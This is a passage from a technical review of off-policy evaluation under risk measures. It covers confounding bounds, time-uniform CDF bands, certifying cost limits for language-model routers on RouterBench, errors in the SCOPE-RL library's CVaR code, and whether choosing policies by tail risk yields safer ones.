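Two papers apply similar bounds to related problems. *Hidden Tails* (2026) bounds the CVaR of a predictor's errors when past decisions hid some of the outcomes, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. With a yes-or-no outcome, each hidden case has only two possible errors, and the upper bound gives the larger one the highest probability that Γ allows. Knowing the distribution of observed cases exactly would not narrow the resulting range to a single value. *Doubly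 valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) bounds survival curves, which show the probability 1 − F(t) that a patient lives beyond time t.

The effect of confounding is much harder to bound in long episodes, because the errors in the individual weights multiply. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight confounding at every decision can heavily bias estimates of the mean. When confounding affects only one decision in an episode, the paper's bounds are tight enough to compare policies in simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children.

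### Logs that are still growing

Many recommenders learn while they collect data, and operators want to check the results as they come in. UnO's guarantee covers neither case. If an operator recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of data, the probability that at least one interval misses the true mean is about 19%.

The one-step band of Waudby-Smith and colleagues covers both. With the stated probability, it contains the true CDF at every threshold and every sample size. This works because a learning policy fixes its action probabilities before it draws each action, so the next value of w · 1{R ≤ t} is correct on average whatever happened earlier. The proof turns the accumulated errors into the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are at best fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A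 band that excludes only the CDFs under which the wealth would have reached 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true one, however often the operator looks.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the band using an experiment with two equally likely actions, so the weights are 0 and 2. For 90% coverage, their formula gives a margin at the median of about 0.24 after 1,000 records and 0.025 after 100,000. OPRA's second bound also gives 0.025 for 100,000 records, but it holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. In the tail, the margin is larger relative to the probability being estimated. At the 5% level it is about 0.03 after 100,000 records, so the true 5% quantile could lie between roughly the estimated 2% and 8% quantiles.

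The log must record the propensity at the time of each decision, and the learning policy must choose actions at random. Thompson sampling qualifies because it picks actions by sampling from its current posterior distribution. Upper confidence bound algorithms do not qualify because they always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which gives every other action a propensity of zero.

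The CDF band also assumes that the target distribution stays fixed. The band Hultberg and colleagues published in October 2026 instead covers the average CDF over the log. In the example with rising dislikes, it would cover the average of 10%, but not necessarily the 20% at release.

The width of Hultberg and colleagues' band depends on the order in which the outcomes arrive. Every threshold lies in a gap between two neighbouring past outcomes. When a new outcome splits that gap, the band at that threshold becomes slightly wider than it would otherwise be. With independent outcomes, splits soon become rare, and the gap around a typical threshold has been split about 18 times after 10,000 outcomes. Without weights, the margin at such a threshold is then about 0.03 at 95% confidence, roughly twice that of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which requires independent outcomes and a fixed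 sample size.

A strong trend can make splits much more frequent. If every outcome is lower than the one before, each new outcome splits the gap at the bottom of the distribution, and the band there never becomes informative. An operator whose results keep getting worse would therefore learn least about the worst outcomes. Hultberg and colleagues acknowledge that trends can widen the band. Their experiments mostly show single runs on simulated data.

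Neither band fully handles a recommender that changes its users' tastes. Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that earlier recommendations don't affect later users or their responses. Hultberg and colleagues allow any dependence on the past, but their average then describes how the target policy would have done with users whose tastes the old recommender had shaped.

### What the log can reveal

The average importance weight is a simple check on the log. It should be close to 1 if the propensities are correct and overlap is full, with a standard error of √((E[w²] − 1)/n). In the first section's clinic example, E[w²] is 2, so the standard error is 0.01 with 10,000 records. If the software recorded a propensity of 20% for the new treatment but gave it 25% of the time, the average weight would be about 1.125, more than ten standard errors too high.

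Missing overlap lowers the average weight. It would be about 0.97 for the clinic that never gave the new treatment to pregnant patients. In long episodes, however, the average can also be low because the log happens to lack the rare episodes with very large weights, as in the 200-step example.

Errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose the log gives a propensity of 20% for everyone, but the true propensity was 10% for men and 30% for women. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 1, but it is 0.75 for men and 1.25 for women. The operator should therefore check the average within each group, but can do so only for characteristics the log contains.

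Hidden confounding can pass all of these checks. In Jeunen and London's example, 42% of the records have a weight of 1/0.42 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the average weight is exactly 1. They prove that the average is always 1 when the operator estimates the propensities by counting actions. Comparing the propensities with the frequencies of the logged actions doesn't reveal the confounding either, because the two are the same numbers.

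To detect drift, an operator can compare weighted CDFs from earlier and later parts of the log. In the example with rising dislikes, the estimates for the two halves would be about 5% and 15%. With 1,000 episodes, the difference is only slightly more than two standard errors, so the operator could easily miss a slower drift. The log contains no evidence of a change that begins after its last record.

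New data from randomized decisions can reveal errors in estimates made from the log. If the streaming service showed the niche item to 100 randomly chosen users, about 40 would accept it, far fewer than the 86 predicted from the log.

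## Certifying a cost limit for language-model routers

A language-model router is a policy that decides which model answers each request. It saves money by sending easy requests to cheap models. Before switching to a new router, an operator may want evidence that at least 95% or 99% of requests will stay within a budget. In *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, Pauline Bourigault and Emmanuelle Bourigault (2026) study whether an old log can provide this evidence when the operator also used that log to pick the router.

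Here, a request fails if it costs more than the budget t, so the failure rate is the exceedance probability at t. Keeping the 99% quantile of cost within t means keeping this rate to at most 1%.

### The certificate, term by term

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures, divided by the number of logged requests:

ê = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{Cᵢ > t},

where Cᵢ is the cost of request i. (The complementary estimator from the cliff grid is 1 minus this number.) The certificate is an upper bound on the true failure rate:

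U = ê + √(2s²ℓ / n) + 7 · w_max · ℓ / (3(n − 1)), with ℓ = ln(2KM/δ).

Here s² is the sample variance of the values wᵢ · 1{Cᵢ > t}, w_max is the largest possible weight, K is the number of candidate routers, M is the number of budgets the operator wants to check, and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong bound.

The second term allows for chance variation in the number of failures in the log and in their weights. The third allows for failures that are missing from the log by chance. Without it, U would be zero whenever the log contained no failures, because ê and s² would both be zero.

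The term ℓ accounts for the search over candidates. The certificate divides the error probability δ among its K × M bounds, as UnO does with its key points, so the operator can use the same log to choose among the candidates in any way. With one budget and δ = 0.05, ℓ is 3.7 for one candidate, 7.2 for 32 and 10.6 for 1,024.

Suppose the old router picked one of five models at random for each of 3,640 requests. If a candidate router always picks the same model for a given request, each logged request gets a weight of 5 when the logged model matches the candidate's choice, which happens about 728 times, and 0 otherwise. The operator wants a failure rate of at most 5%.

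| | 32 candidates, 8 failures | 32 candidates, 9 failures | 1 candidate, 16 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 1.10% | 1.24% | 2.20% |
| Allowance for variation | 1.47% | 1.56% | 1.49% |
| Allowance for missing failures | 2.29% | 2.29% | 1.18% |
| Upper bound U | 4.86% | 5.09% | 4.87% |

With 32 candidates, a router passes with up to 8 logged failures. If the operator had considered only one router from the start, that router could have passed with up to 16.

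If no candidate passes, the result is "inconclusive", because even a safe router may not pass. A router with a true failure rate of 2% is well within the limit, but it would have about 15 logged failures in this example, too many to pass among 32 candidates. The operator can keep the old router, collect more logs or try a candidate on a little live traffic. If several candidates pass, the procedure picks the one with the highest estimated quality, but it doesn't guarantee that estimate.

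The certificate requires recorded propensities and a known largest weight. The operator must also fix the candidates, budgets and sample size without looking at the log. Checking repeatedly as the log grows requires a time-uniform band instead.

### Picking and checking on the same data

When an operator compares many routers, the one that looks safest in the log often does so by chance. Bourigault and Bourigault simulated 32 candidates that all failed slightly more often than the limit allowed. A certificate that left out the allowances for searching and tuning approved one of them in about 10% of runs, twice the nominal 5%. In a harder test on real router data, a different bound without the search allowance wrongly approved a router in 26% of runs with 32 candidates, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. With the allowance, the highest rate of wrong approval was 0.8%.

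The allowance requires relatively little extra data. In a simulation where routers chose among the same five models, increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 125 raised the number of logs needed from about 15,000 to 27,000. The formula counts candidates but does not account for how much they differ, so a list of five routers, each repeated 25 times, needed almost as many logs as a list of 125 distinct routers.

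An operator could instead pick the router on half of the log and certify it on the other half. This avoids the search allowance, but it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data in the simulation and 6.6 to 11 times as much on the real router data. There, the router picked on the first half was often only just under the cost limit, and the second half was too small to certify it.

A separate sample is also not enough if the operator ignores the estimate's error. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, tested routers that could decline requests. Each router had to answer a minimum share of requests and keep its average error on those below a limit. Every model's result was available for every prompt, so each router could be tested directly, without weights. The cheapest router that met both requirements on a test sample violated at least one of them on new data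 in 32% of deployments. Picking the router on one sample and checking its estimates on another still led to violations in 21%.

Requiring each router to clear both limits by 10 percentage points reduced violations to 1.8% of deployments, and the rule still deployed a router in 86% of cases. Hu and colleagues reduced violations further, to 0.7%, by combining bootstrap bounds with a smaller margin. Their rule can keep the cheapest router, replace it or deploy none. It replaced the cheapest router in 77% of cases, which made the service more expensive to run.

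*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses a different method to reduce the statistical penalty for searching over many configurations. It chooses among 24 language-model configurations by the 10th percentile of their answers' scores. It uses 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum for each configuration and 2,500 fresh prompts to test it. The strongest result has to pass at an error level of δ/K, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. This raised the certified minimum by 1.5 points out of 100 compared with testing every configuration at δ/K. The minimum was correct for the chosen configuration in 96.4% of 500 trials, against a target of 95%. But the scores come from a jury of AI models, so the certificate doesn't cover harm that the jury doesn't detect.

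### How a summary can hide who failed

Some pipelines may delete individual records and keep only summaries, such as the weighted CDF estimate at the budget t. For each candidate, this estimate sums w · 1{C ≤ t} over the records, so every failure (C > t) adds zero.

Suppose an old router chose between models X and Y with equal probability. One candidate always uses X and the other always uses Y, so every matching record has a weight of 2. Here are two different logs of four requests:

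| Request | First log | Second log | Stored for X | Stored for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, within budget | X, within budget | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | X, failure | Y, failure | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Y, within budget | Y, within budget | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | X, failure | Y, failure | 0 | 0 |

In the first log, X failed on two of its three requests and Y never failed. In the second, the two models' results were swapped. Both logs store the same values because a failure by either model is recorded as a zero for both candidates.

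In a larger log, the successes still provide weak evidence about which model is safer. Suppose 2,000 requests are split at random between the two models. If X fails 1% of the time, about 990 of its requests stay within budget, and if it fails 0.5% of the time, about 995 do. But the number of requests X receives also varies by chance, so the count of successes has a standard deviation of about 22, much larger than the difference of 5. The count of failures is about 10 in the first case and 5 in the second, with a standard deviation of only 2 or 3.

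Bourigault and Bourigault work out how much data this loss costs for a family of problems in which each candidate always uses its own model and the old router chose that model with probability 1/w_max. One candidate's failure rate is below the limit 1 − p by a margin m, and the others are above it by m. For a fixed chance of finding the safe candidate, the number of logs needed grows in proportion to

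- w_max · (1 − p) · ln(K/δ) / m² with full logs;
- w_max · p · ln(K/δ) / m² with only the weighted in-budget indicators.

The second rate is larger by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 19 at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level. The proof covers every way of analysing the stored indicators, so no method that uses only them can remove this factor. If the margin is always half the allowed failure rate, moving from 99% to 99.9% requires 10 times as many logs when they are kept in full, but 100 times as many when only the indicators are kept.

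In a simulation with two equally likely models and a 99% limit, an exact test needed about 421,000 logs when it had only the indicators and 6,800 when it also had the number of requests per model. The request counts made no difference when there was only one candidate and it had produced the log, because every missing success was then known to be that candidate's failure.

### Two totals that repair it

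The fix is to store two more numbers for each candidate, the sum of all its weights and the sum of their squares. Subtracting the in-budget sums from these totals gives the same sums for the failures, which are all that is needed to compute ê and s².

For the router with 8 failures among its 728 matching requests, the weights of the 720 successes sum to 3,600 and their squares sum to 18,000. Over all 728 requests, the sums are 3,640 and 18,200. Subtracting leaves 40 and 200 for the failures, so the estimated failure rate is 40/3,640, or 1.10%, and the upper bound is again 4.86%. Applying the same kind of bound to the successes alone would show only that at least 84% of requests stay within budget.

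For 32 candidates, the repair requires storing 64 extra numbers, regardless of the log's length. It works at every budget for which the pipeline stored the in-budget sums and sums of squares, but it can't evaluate a router created after the pipeline deleted the records.

An operator who still has the raw log can count failures directly. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to some methods that start from a CDF. For example, the weighted CDF at the highest possible cost equals the average weight, so a pipeline that stores this value has kept the first total. Bourigault and Bourigault don't show how often real pipelines keep only the in-budget indicators.

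### Five models and 36,481 prompts

RouterBench is a public dataset of the answer quality and dollar cost of five language models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, on 36,481 prompts. The researchers used 10,944 prompts to build routers and set the budgets, and the rest to create logs and calculate true failure rates. For each log, they kept only the cost and quality of the model that the old router had chosen.

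They compared the exceedance certificate with a bound computed from the in-budget records. The second bound is the interval UnO uses at a single threshold, without trimming large values. The table shows how many logs each method needed to certify one of 32 routers in 90% of runs. In one setup, the old router picked a model at random for every request. In the other, it did so for 20% of requests and used Mistral-7B for the rest.

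| Required share within budget | Random choices | Exceedance certificate | In-budget certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | all | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 90% | 20% | 4,400 | 6,500 |
| 95% | all | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 95% | 20% | 8,600 | 13,700 |
| 99% | all | 8,600 | over 300,000 |
| 99% | 20% | 50,300 | 119,700 |

The advantage was largest with fully random logs. When the old router mostly used Mistral-7B, its choices were closer to those of the routers that could pass, so the weights of ordinary requests varied less and the in-budget bound improved.

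The difference changed which router the operator would release. With 3,640 fully random logs and a 95% limit, the exceedance certificate approved a router in all 300 runs, and the released routers had an average quality of 0.607. The in-budget certificate approved one in only 0.3% of runs. In the other runs, the operator fell back on Mistral-7B for every request, so average quality was 0.305. The best router that met the limit had a quality of 0.614. The most accurate candidate reached 0.779, but more than 90% of its requests went over budget.

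None of the valid methods approved an unsafe router in this comparison. A third method, which uses the weights to correct for how often each model appears in the log, reached a quality of 0.608. The gain therefore comes from using information about failures or total weights, not from one particular formula.

### Reasoning models and fresh problems

The second study used the number of generated tokens as the cost. Seven configurations of open-weight models each answered 14,000 maths problems, which produced 98,000 generations. Six of the configurations were three Qwen3 models, each run with reasoning on and off, and the seventh was a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Reasoning made the Qwen3 answers about five times longer. The researchers capped every answer at 8,192 tokens.

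With fully random logs and a requirement that 90% of answers stay within 2,161 tokens, the exceedance certificate needed about 8,500 logs and the in-budget certificate needed 46,200. When the requirement was that 95% of answers stay within 3,509 tokens, the exceedance certificate needed 11,800 logs and the in-budget certificate needed more than 98,000.

Bourigault and Bourigault then certified a router using a log of 9,800 problems, each with one model's answer, and tested it on 2,000 new problems. A tighter exceedance bound, which uses the same gambling argument as the time-uniform bands, limited the router's rate of going over budget to at most 9.7%, just under the 10% limit. The router mostly used the largest Qwen3 model without reasoning. It went over budget on 102 of the new problems (5.1%) and answered 90.2% correctly. Always using the same model with reasoning would have gone over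 budget on 53% of the problems and answered 88.2% correctly, partly because the token cap cut off many of its answers.

The guarantee applies only if new problems come from the same two sources, in the same proportions, as those in the log. Testing one router on one log can't establish whether such bounds hold 95% of the time. The fresh answers alone give a failure rate of roughly 4% to 6%, a more precise result than the 9.7% limit from nearly five times as many logged problems. This kind of check is unusually easy with language models because an operator can run stored prompts through a chosen router without showing the answers to users. Operators can still use old logs to narrow down the candidates without paying for new answers from each one.

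### What a log without failures can prove

Suppose a candidate has no failures in the log. The first two terms of the certificate are then zero, which leaves

U = 7 · w_max · ℓ / (3(n − 1)).

With a largest weight of 5, one candidate, one budget and δ = 0.05, ℓ is ln(40), or 3.69, and U is about 43/(n − 1). Bounding the failure rate at 1% therefore takes about 4,300 logs with no failures for this candidate, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 43 million. A service with a million requests a day would need 43 days of fully random routing among five models to collect that many, and a single failure would make the result inconclusive at that sample size.

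A better formula could reduce these numbers by at most a factor of about three. If the candidate router's true failure rate is 1% and the old router chose the same model as the candidate a fifth of the time, each record has a 0.2% chance of showing one of the candidate's failures. A log of 1,500 requests then shows none of these failures about 5% of the time. A rule that approves routers based on a shorter log with no failures would therefore wrongly approve this one more than 5% of the time. For a failure rate of one in a million, the minimum is about 15 million requests.

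The same term accounts for most of the data needed on RouterBench. With 32 candidates and fully random logs, a router with no logged failures needs about 1,670 logs to pass at the 95% level and 8,350 at the 99% level. In practice, the certificate needed 1,900 and 8,600 logs, so the first routers to pass must have had almost no failures.

Operators who are still collecting a log can reduce the second term by using failure-prone models more often. For a fixed target router, the best probability of logging a model is proportional to the router's probability of choosing it times the square root of its failure rate. Suppose the router sends 90% of requests to a cheap model that fails 1% of the time, and 10% to an expensive one that fails 25% of the time. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so operators should use the expensive model for 36% of logged requests instead of 10%.

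On RouterBench, this reduced the number of logs needed by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3 for routers whose failure rate was 10% or 20% below the limit. It helped little when the failure rate was half the limit, because the third term then dominated. It made almost no difference in the reasoning study.

### How bad can the failures be?

A limit on the failure rate, like any limit on a quantile, does not limit how much each failure costs. A router that exceeds a one-cent budget on 1% of requests could spend two cents or twenty dollars on each of those requests.

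*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies operators for whom this difference is critical. The operator has a fixed total budget and learns what a response costs only after it ends, so one very long response can use up the remaining money and leave none for later tasks. The paper's router estimates how likely each model's response is to exceed each of several lengths. At the tightest budgets, it solved more than twice as many maths and science problems as the best alternative tested. But it learns while serving requests, so an operator can't use it to find out before release how high the worst costs will be.

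If the largest possible cost D is known, an exceedance certificate also gives a limit on CVaR, because for costs

CVaR(α) = ∫ min(1, (1 − F(t))/α) dt, with t running from 0 to D.

The certificate for the reasoning router shows that 90% of answers stay within 2,161 tokens, but up to 9.7% could still reach the cap of 8,192. The longest 10% of answers could therefore average about 8,000 tokens, and this bound is hardly more informative than the cap itself.

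Certifying several budgets at once tightens this limit, but it must still allow for failures missing from the logs. With 3,640 fully random logs and 32 candidates, U is never below 2.3%. The limit on the 5% CVaR is therefore at least 2.3/5, or 46%, of D, even if every logged request was almost free. With 24,000 logs and 20 budgets, the limit could fall to 10% of D.

The bounds in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* also hold for a policy selected using the log, even from an infinite class, but their margin for CVaR is the CDF error times D/α. With 32 fixed routers and five equally likely models, the sharper of these bounds requires about 29 million logs to reduce the margin on the 5% CVaR to D/10. An exceedance bound can be tighter when high costs are rare, because its margin shrinks as the number of failures falls.

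Limiting a router's average cost in its worst cases can take many observations, even when they come from the chosen router itself. Pariente and Indelman use a CVaR bound for costs simulated under the policy being evaluated. The bound equals the largest possible cost until the allowed error in the CDF falls below α, the fraction of worst cases being averaged. At 95% confidence, that takes about 600 observations for the worst 5%, 15,000 for the worst 1% and 1.5 million for the worst 0.1%.

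Conformal risk control adjusts a setting until the expected loss is below a limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends it to control CVaR directly. This extension could suit a router with one threshold for when to use an expensive model. Its guarantee requires that the loss change in only one direction as the setting changes, and that the calibration data be exchangeable with future data. Logs from a different router generally don't meet the second requirement.

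Another option is to collect new data where it helps most. The step-by-step sampling method of Bourigault and colleagues uses a small pilot sample to choose which steps to sample. If the pilot misses a rare, high-cost outcome, the method samples too little from the step that produces it. In tests where language models reviewed their own answers, this made the squared error 38% and 77% higher than under equal sampling for two of six models. A version that also accounts for how often the policy reaches each step cut the error to less than a tenth of the equal-sampling error for all six. These results measure estimation error, and the method doesn't yet provide a guaranteed CVaR limit for a finite number of model calls.

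## Choosing which policies to test live: the SCOPE-RL library

SCOPE-RL is an open-source Python library that trains policies from logged data, evaluates them and ranks them for live testing. Kiyohara and colleagues released it in 2023. They grouped the CDF estimators of Chandak and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues under the name "cumulative distribution OPE".

### From a log to a shortlist

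The library's worked example uses a small simulated environment. The behaviour policy takes a random action 30% of the time, so every action has a propensity above zero. It produces two logs of 10,000 episodes each. SCOPE-RL trains three networks on the first log and makes three versions of each, with different levels of randomness, which gives nine candidate policies. It evaluates them on the second log so that no policy is judged on the data used to train it.

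The user can estimate each candidate's CDF in five ways:

- the direct method;
- weighting whole episodes, as UnO does;
- a doubly robust estimator;
- self-normalised versions of the weighted and doubly robust estimators.

The library computes the mean, variance, CVaR and interquartile range from each CDF. It then ranks the candidates, using their 30% quantile in the example, and the top k go on to a live test.

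The doubly robust estimator multiplies its correction by the weight of the whole episode. In 2023, the step-by-step recursive version was still a planned addition. Of the five estimators, only the direct method avoided the huge weights of long episodes.

### What the code computes

Kiyohara and colleagues describe CVaR correctly as an average of the lowest returns, but the formula they print leaves out the division by α:

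∫ G · 1{G ≤ q(α)} dF(G).

The inequality in their formula for the quantile q(α) is also reversed. SCOPE-RL's *Source code for scope_rl.ope.discrete.cumulative_distribution_estimators* (2023) instead places the returns on a grid and finds the first grid point where the estimated CDF is above α. It then averages all returns up to that point, dividing by the value of the CDF there.

This works well for a smooth distribution on a fine grid, but it can fail badly for policy B from the first section, which returns −28 in 5% of episodes and 12 in the rest. The table uses the correct quantile in the printed formula and ignores rounding to the grid.

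| | Correct value | Printed formula | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% CVaR | −28 | −1.4 | 10 |
| 10% CVaR | −8 | 10 | 10 |

The CDF equals 0.05 at −28, which is not above 0.05, so the code moves on to 12 and averages every episode.

The direct method has a more serious problem. According to its documentation, it predicts the probability that the return is at most t, but the code predicts the expected return from each starting state and makes a histogram of these predictions. If all of policy B's episodes start in the same state and the model is perfect, the histogram has a single bar at 10, so the estimated variance is zero and every CVaR is 10.

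The doubly robust code uses the same predictions. With a single starting state, it reduces to plain weighting below the predicted mean and to the complementary estimator above it. Before clipping and repair, the weights still make the estimate correct on average, but the model does not improve it in the lower tail.

The grid can also hide bad outcomes, because the code moves any return below the lowest grid point up to that point. One of the paper's examples uses a grid from 0 to 10, on which a return of −28 would count as roughly zero. A grid that starts well below the lowest logged return causes the opposite error, because the plain weighting code then assigns the worst episode's weight to the bottom of the grid. If that episode has a weight of 500 in a log of 10,000 episodes, the worst 5% of the estimated distribution is a return that never occurred.

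Before relying on the library's risk estimates, a user should run the installed version on artificial data with a known answer, such as policy B's returns. The grid should reach the worst possible return. For an important decision, it is safer to recompute CVaR from the logged returns and weights, splitting the last step as in the five-episode example. The library's "interquartile range" runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile by default, so a user who wants quartiles has to set the level to 25%.

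### Why a live test comes afterwards

Kiyohara and colleagues consider it unwise to choose a production policy from offline estimates alone, because bias and variance can make the estimates inaccurate. They recommend using the estimates to remove poor candidates and then comparing the rest in an A/B test, which assigns users to policies at random. The test measures each policy's returns directly, so it needs no importance weights or outcome model. It also runs on current users, whose tastes may have changed since the log ended.

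However, an A/B test exposes people to every policy in it, so the operator can try only a few. A short live test, like a small log, may also contain no cases of a rare harm, so a good result is weak evidence against offline estimates that show a risk of very poor outcomes.

### Measuring the risk of a shortlist

An estimator that is accurate on average can still put a harmful policy into the live test. To measure this risk, Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, borrow the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's gain by its volatility. Their version treats the k shortlisted policies as a portfolio:

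SharpeRatio@k = (best@k − J(β)) / std@k.

Here J is a policy's true mean return, best@k is the highest J on the shortlist, and std@k is the standard deviation of J across the shortlist. The behaviour policy β is also a candidate.

In the following invented example, k is 3 and policy E is dangerous:

| Policy | True mean return | Cautious estimator | Optimistic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
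| C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 11 | 2.5 | 11 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 10.5 |

Each estimator makes one error of 8.5, so both have a mean squared error of 18.1. Both rank C first, and their rankings each have a correlation of 0.8 with the true ranking. But the cautious estimator's shortlist is C, D and the behaviour policy, while the optimistic estimator's is C, D and E.

The best policy on each shortlist improves on the behaviour policy by 2. The standard deviation is 0.82 on the cautious shortlist and 4.5 on the optimistic one, so SharpeRatio@3 is 2.4 for the cautious estimator and 0.44 for the optimistic one. Kiyohara and colleagues give a similar example in which two estimators have the same squared error (11.3), rank correlation and regret (the gap between the best candidate and the one the estimator ranks first).

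Oddly, the ratio can fall when a policy on the shortlist improves, because an unusually good policy raises the standard deviation as much as an unusually bad one. Suppose C's true mean return were 20 instead of 12, and the cautious estimator still ranked it first. The standard deviation would rise to 4.5, and the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 2.2.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. Another example in the paper compares an estimator that consistently underestimates returns with a random ranking. The estimator scores higher when the behaviour policy's mean return is 5, the two tie at 10, and the random ranking scores higher at 15, because random picks are more likely to include a policy that beats a strong baseline. An operator in medicine might prefer to keep the strong baseline.

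The ratio also requires the true mean returns, which researchers can get in simulations but an operator can't get from a log before the live test.

### Risk across policies and risk within a policy

SharpeRatio@k measures how much mean returns differ between shortlisted policies, not how much one policy's returns vary between episodes. Policies A and B from the first section both have a mean return of 10, so a shortlist of the two has a standard deviation of zero even though B is far riskier.

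SCOPE-RL can connect the two kinds of risk by replacing each policy's mean return with its CVaR. The 5% CVaR is 10 for A and −28 for B, so the standard deviation across the shortlist becomes 19 and the worst value becomes −28.

The library also reports a safety violation rate, which is the share of shortlisted policies whose performance is below a chosen limit. If the limit is a mean return of 5, the rate for A and B is zero. If the limit is a 5% CVaR of 0, the rate is 50%, because one of the two policies, B, falls below it. Researchers can calculate the rate from true CVaRs in simulations, but an operator who uses estimated CVaRs may miss a violation.

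### The benchmark on seven control tasks

Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimators on seven simulated tasks. Four had continuous actions (Reacher, InvertedPendulum, Hopper and Swimmer) and three had discrete ones (CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot). They ran ten trials per task, each with 10,000 logged episodes and ten candidate policies drawn at random from 24. The maximum episode length was between 30 and 500 steps, depending on the task. The researchers had shortened most episodes to avoid extreme importance weights.

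The estimators were the direct method, per-decision weighting, visitation weighting, and a doubly robust version of each kind of weighting. All five estimate only the mean return, so the benchmark doesn't test the CDF estimators.

The table shows how often SharpeRatio@5 and each accuracy measure disagreed about which estimator was best.

| Accuracy measure | All 70 trials | Hopper (10 trials) | CartPole (10) | MountainCar (10) |
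|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 36 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 42 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Regret | 59 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

If two measures each picked one of the five estimators at random, they would disagree in about 56 of 70 trials. Regret therefore agreed with SharpeRatio@5 no more often than chance, perhaps partly because estimators with the same top policy have the same regret.

In MountainCar, visitation weighting had the lowest squared error and the lowest regret, but its choices after the first three included some of the worst policies. Per-decision weighting scored highest on SharpeRatio@4 and the direct method on SharpeRatio@7, so the best estimator also depended on how many policies were tested live. No estimator was best in every task, and the doubly robust ones did not consistently beat the simpler ones.

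Low variation across the shortlist did not guarantee a good score. In Hopper, the direct method and visitation weighting had almost equally low standard deviations, but visitation weighting consistently chose good policies and had the best ratio. The direct method almost always overestimated poor policies and had the worst ratio.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kiyohara and colleagues suggest testing at least four policies live, because the ratio fluctuates strongly when k is 3 or less. Testing more policies makes the comparison of estimators more stable, but it doesn't make the live test safer, since adding a fourth policy can't raise the worst performance on the shortlist and may lower it.

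### Does choosing by estimated risk give safer policies?

In the benchmark, the estimators of the mean that score best on accuracy measures often differ from those that score best on SharpeRatio@k. There is little evidence on the separate question of whether ranking candidates by estimated CVaR gives an operator a safer policy.

The most direct test is from September 2026. Shihab and colleagues, whose language-model certificates appeared in the previous section, compared selection rules on seven simulated robot-control tasks. For each task, they used 500 logged episodes to choose among 20 candidate policies, then ran the chosen ones.

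| | Chosen by estimated mean | Chosen by estimated 10% CVaR | Chosen by certified 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns below a fixed limit, average of seven tasks | 13.5% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| True 10% CVaR, HalfCheetah (medium) | 2,800 | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| True 10% CVaR, Hopper (medium) | 900 | 1,250 | 1,400 |

In all seven tasks, the policies chosen by either tail-based rule had fewer low returns and a higher CVaR than those chosen by estimated mean. However, the mean return was about 9% lower with the certified rule than with the estimated mean.

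These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Shihab and colleagues caution that they are point estimates without paired confidence intervals. Some of the numbers also seem inconsistent. For the HalfCheetah policy chosen by estimated mean, the paper lists a mean of 4,820, a standard deviation of 412 and a 10% CVaR of 2,800. But the average of the worst 10% of any distribution is at most three standard deviations below its mean, so the CVaR should be at least 3,584. The listed standard deviation may describe something other than individual returns.

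The test also computed CVaR from a score for each logged episode, not from an estimated CDF of returns. The scores were doubly robust estimates with capped weights, calculated separately for each candidate. Like the weighted returns in the coin example, they vary partly because the weights do. A candidate that resembles the behaviour policy has steadier weights, so it tends to have fewer extreme scores. Some of the improvement may come from favouring such candidates, not from measuring their risk. For 23.6% of the 140 candidates, the 10% quantile of the scores was higher than that of the true returns, which made those policies look safer than they were.

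The same study compared selection rules on its 24 language-model configurations, scored out of 100. Choosing by estimated mean gave an average score of 82.4 and a 10th percentile of 49.6. Choosing by estimated CVaR lowered the average to 78.4 but raised the 10th percentile to 61.2. The configuration with the highest mean ranked 18th by 10th percentile. Every configuration answered the test prompts itself, so these results don't show that a log from another policy would have been enough to choose among the configurations.

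A small pilot found the opposite. It used 150 questions to choose among six configurations. The configuration chosen by its certified 10% quantile had a 10th percentile of 0.30 on new questions, compared with 0.65 for the configuration with the highest mean. Tail estimates from so few questions are noisy, and choosing by them can produce a worse tail.

Two other studies provide indirect evidence. *BCPPO* (2026), a study of training methods that limit tail risk, reports that 18 of 175 trained policies met their limit on mean cost but had a CVaR above it, so checking only the mean would have passed all 18. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a study of how to choose logged data for training, reports that choosing by return led to higher costs than choosing at random in 12 of 15 tasks. Neither study tests whether an operator can identify the safer policy from another policy's log.

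A direct test would estimate each candidate's CDF from such a log, choose one policy by mean and another by CVaR, and compare their returns after release. None of these studies does this or tests selection by estimated variance. Low variance alone would be a poor criterion, since a policy that always returns −28 has zero variance.

Shihab and colleagues also tried a compromise that picks the policy with the highest estimated mean among those whose certified 10% quantile is above a chosen limit. In the robot-control tasks, this recovered most of the 9% loss in mean return. An operator could likewise build a shortlist by using the tail estimate to exclude candidates and the mean to rank the rest.
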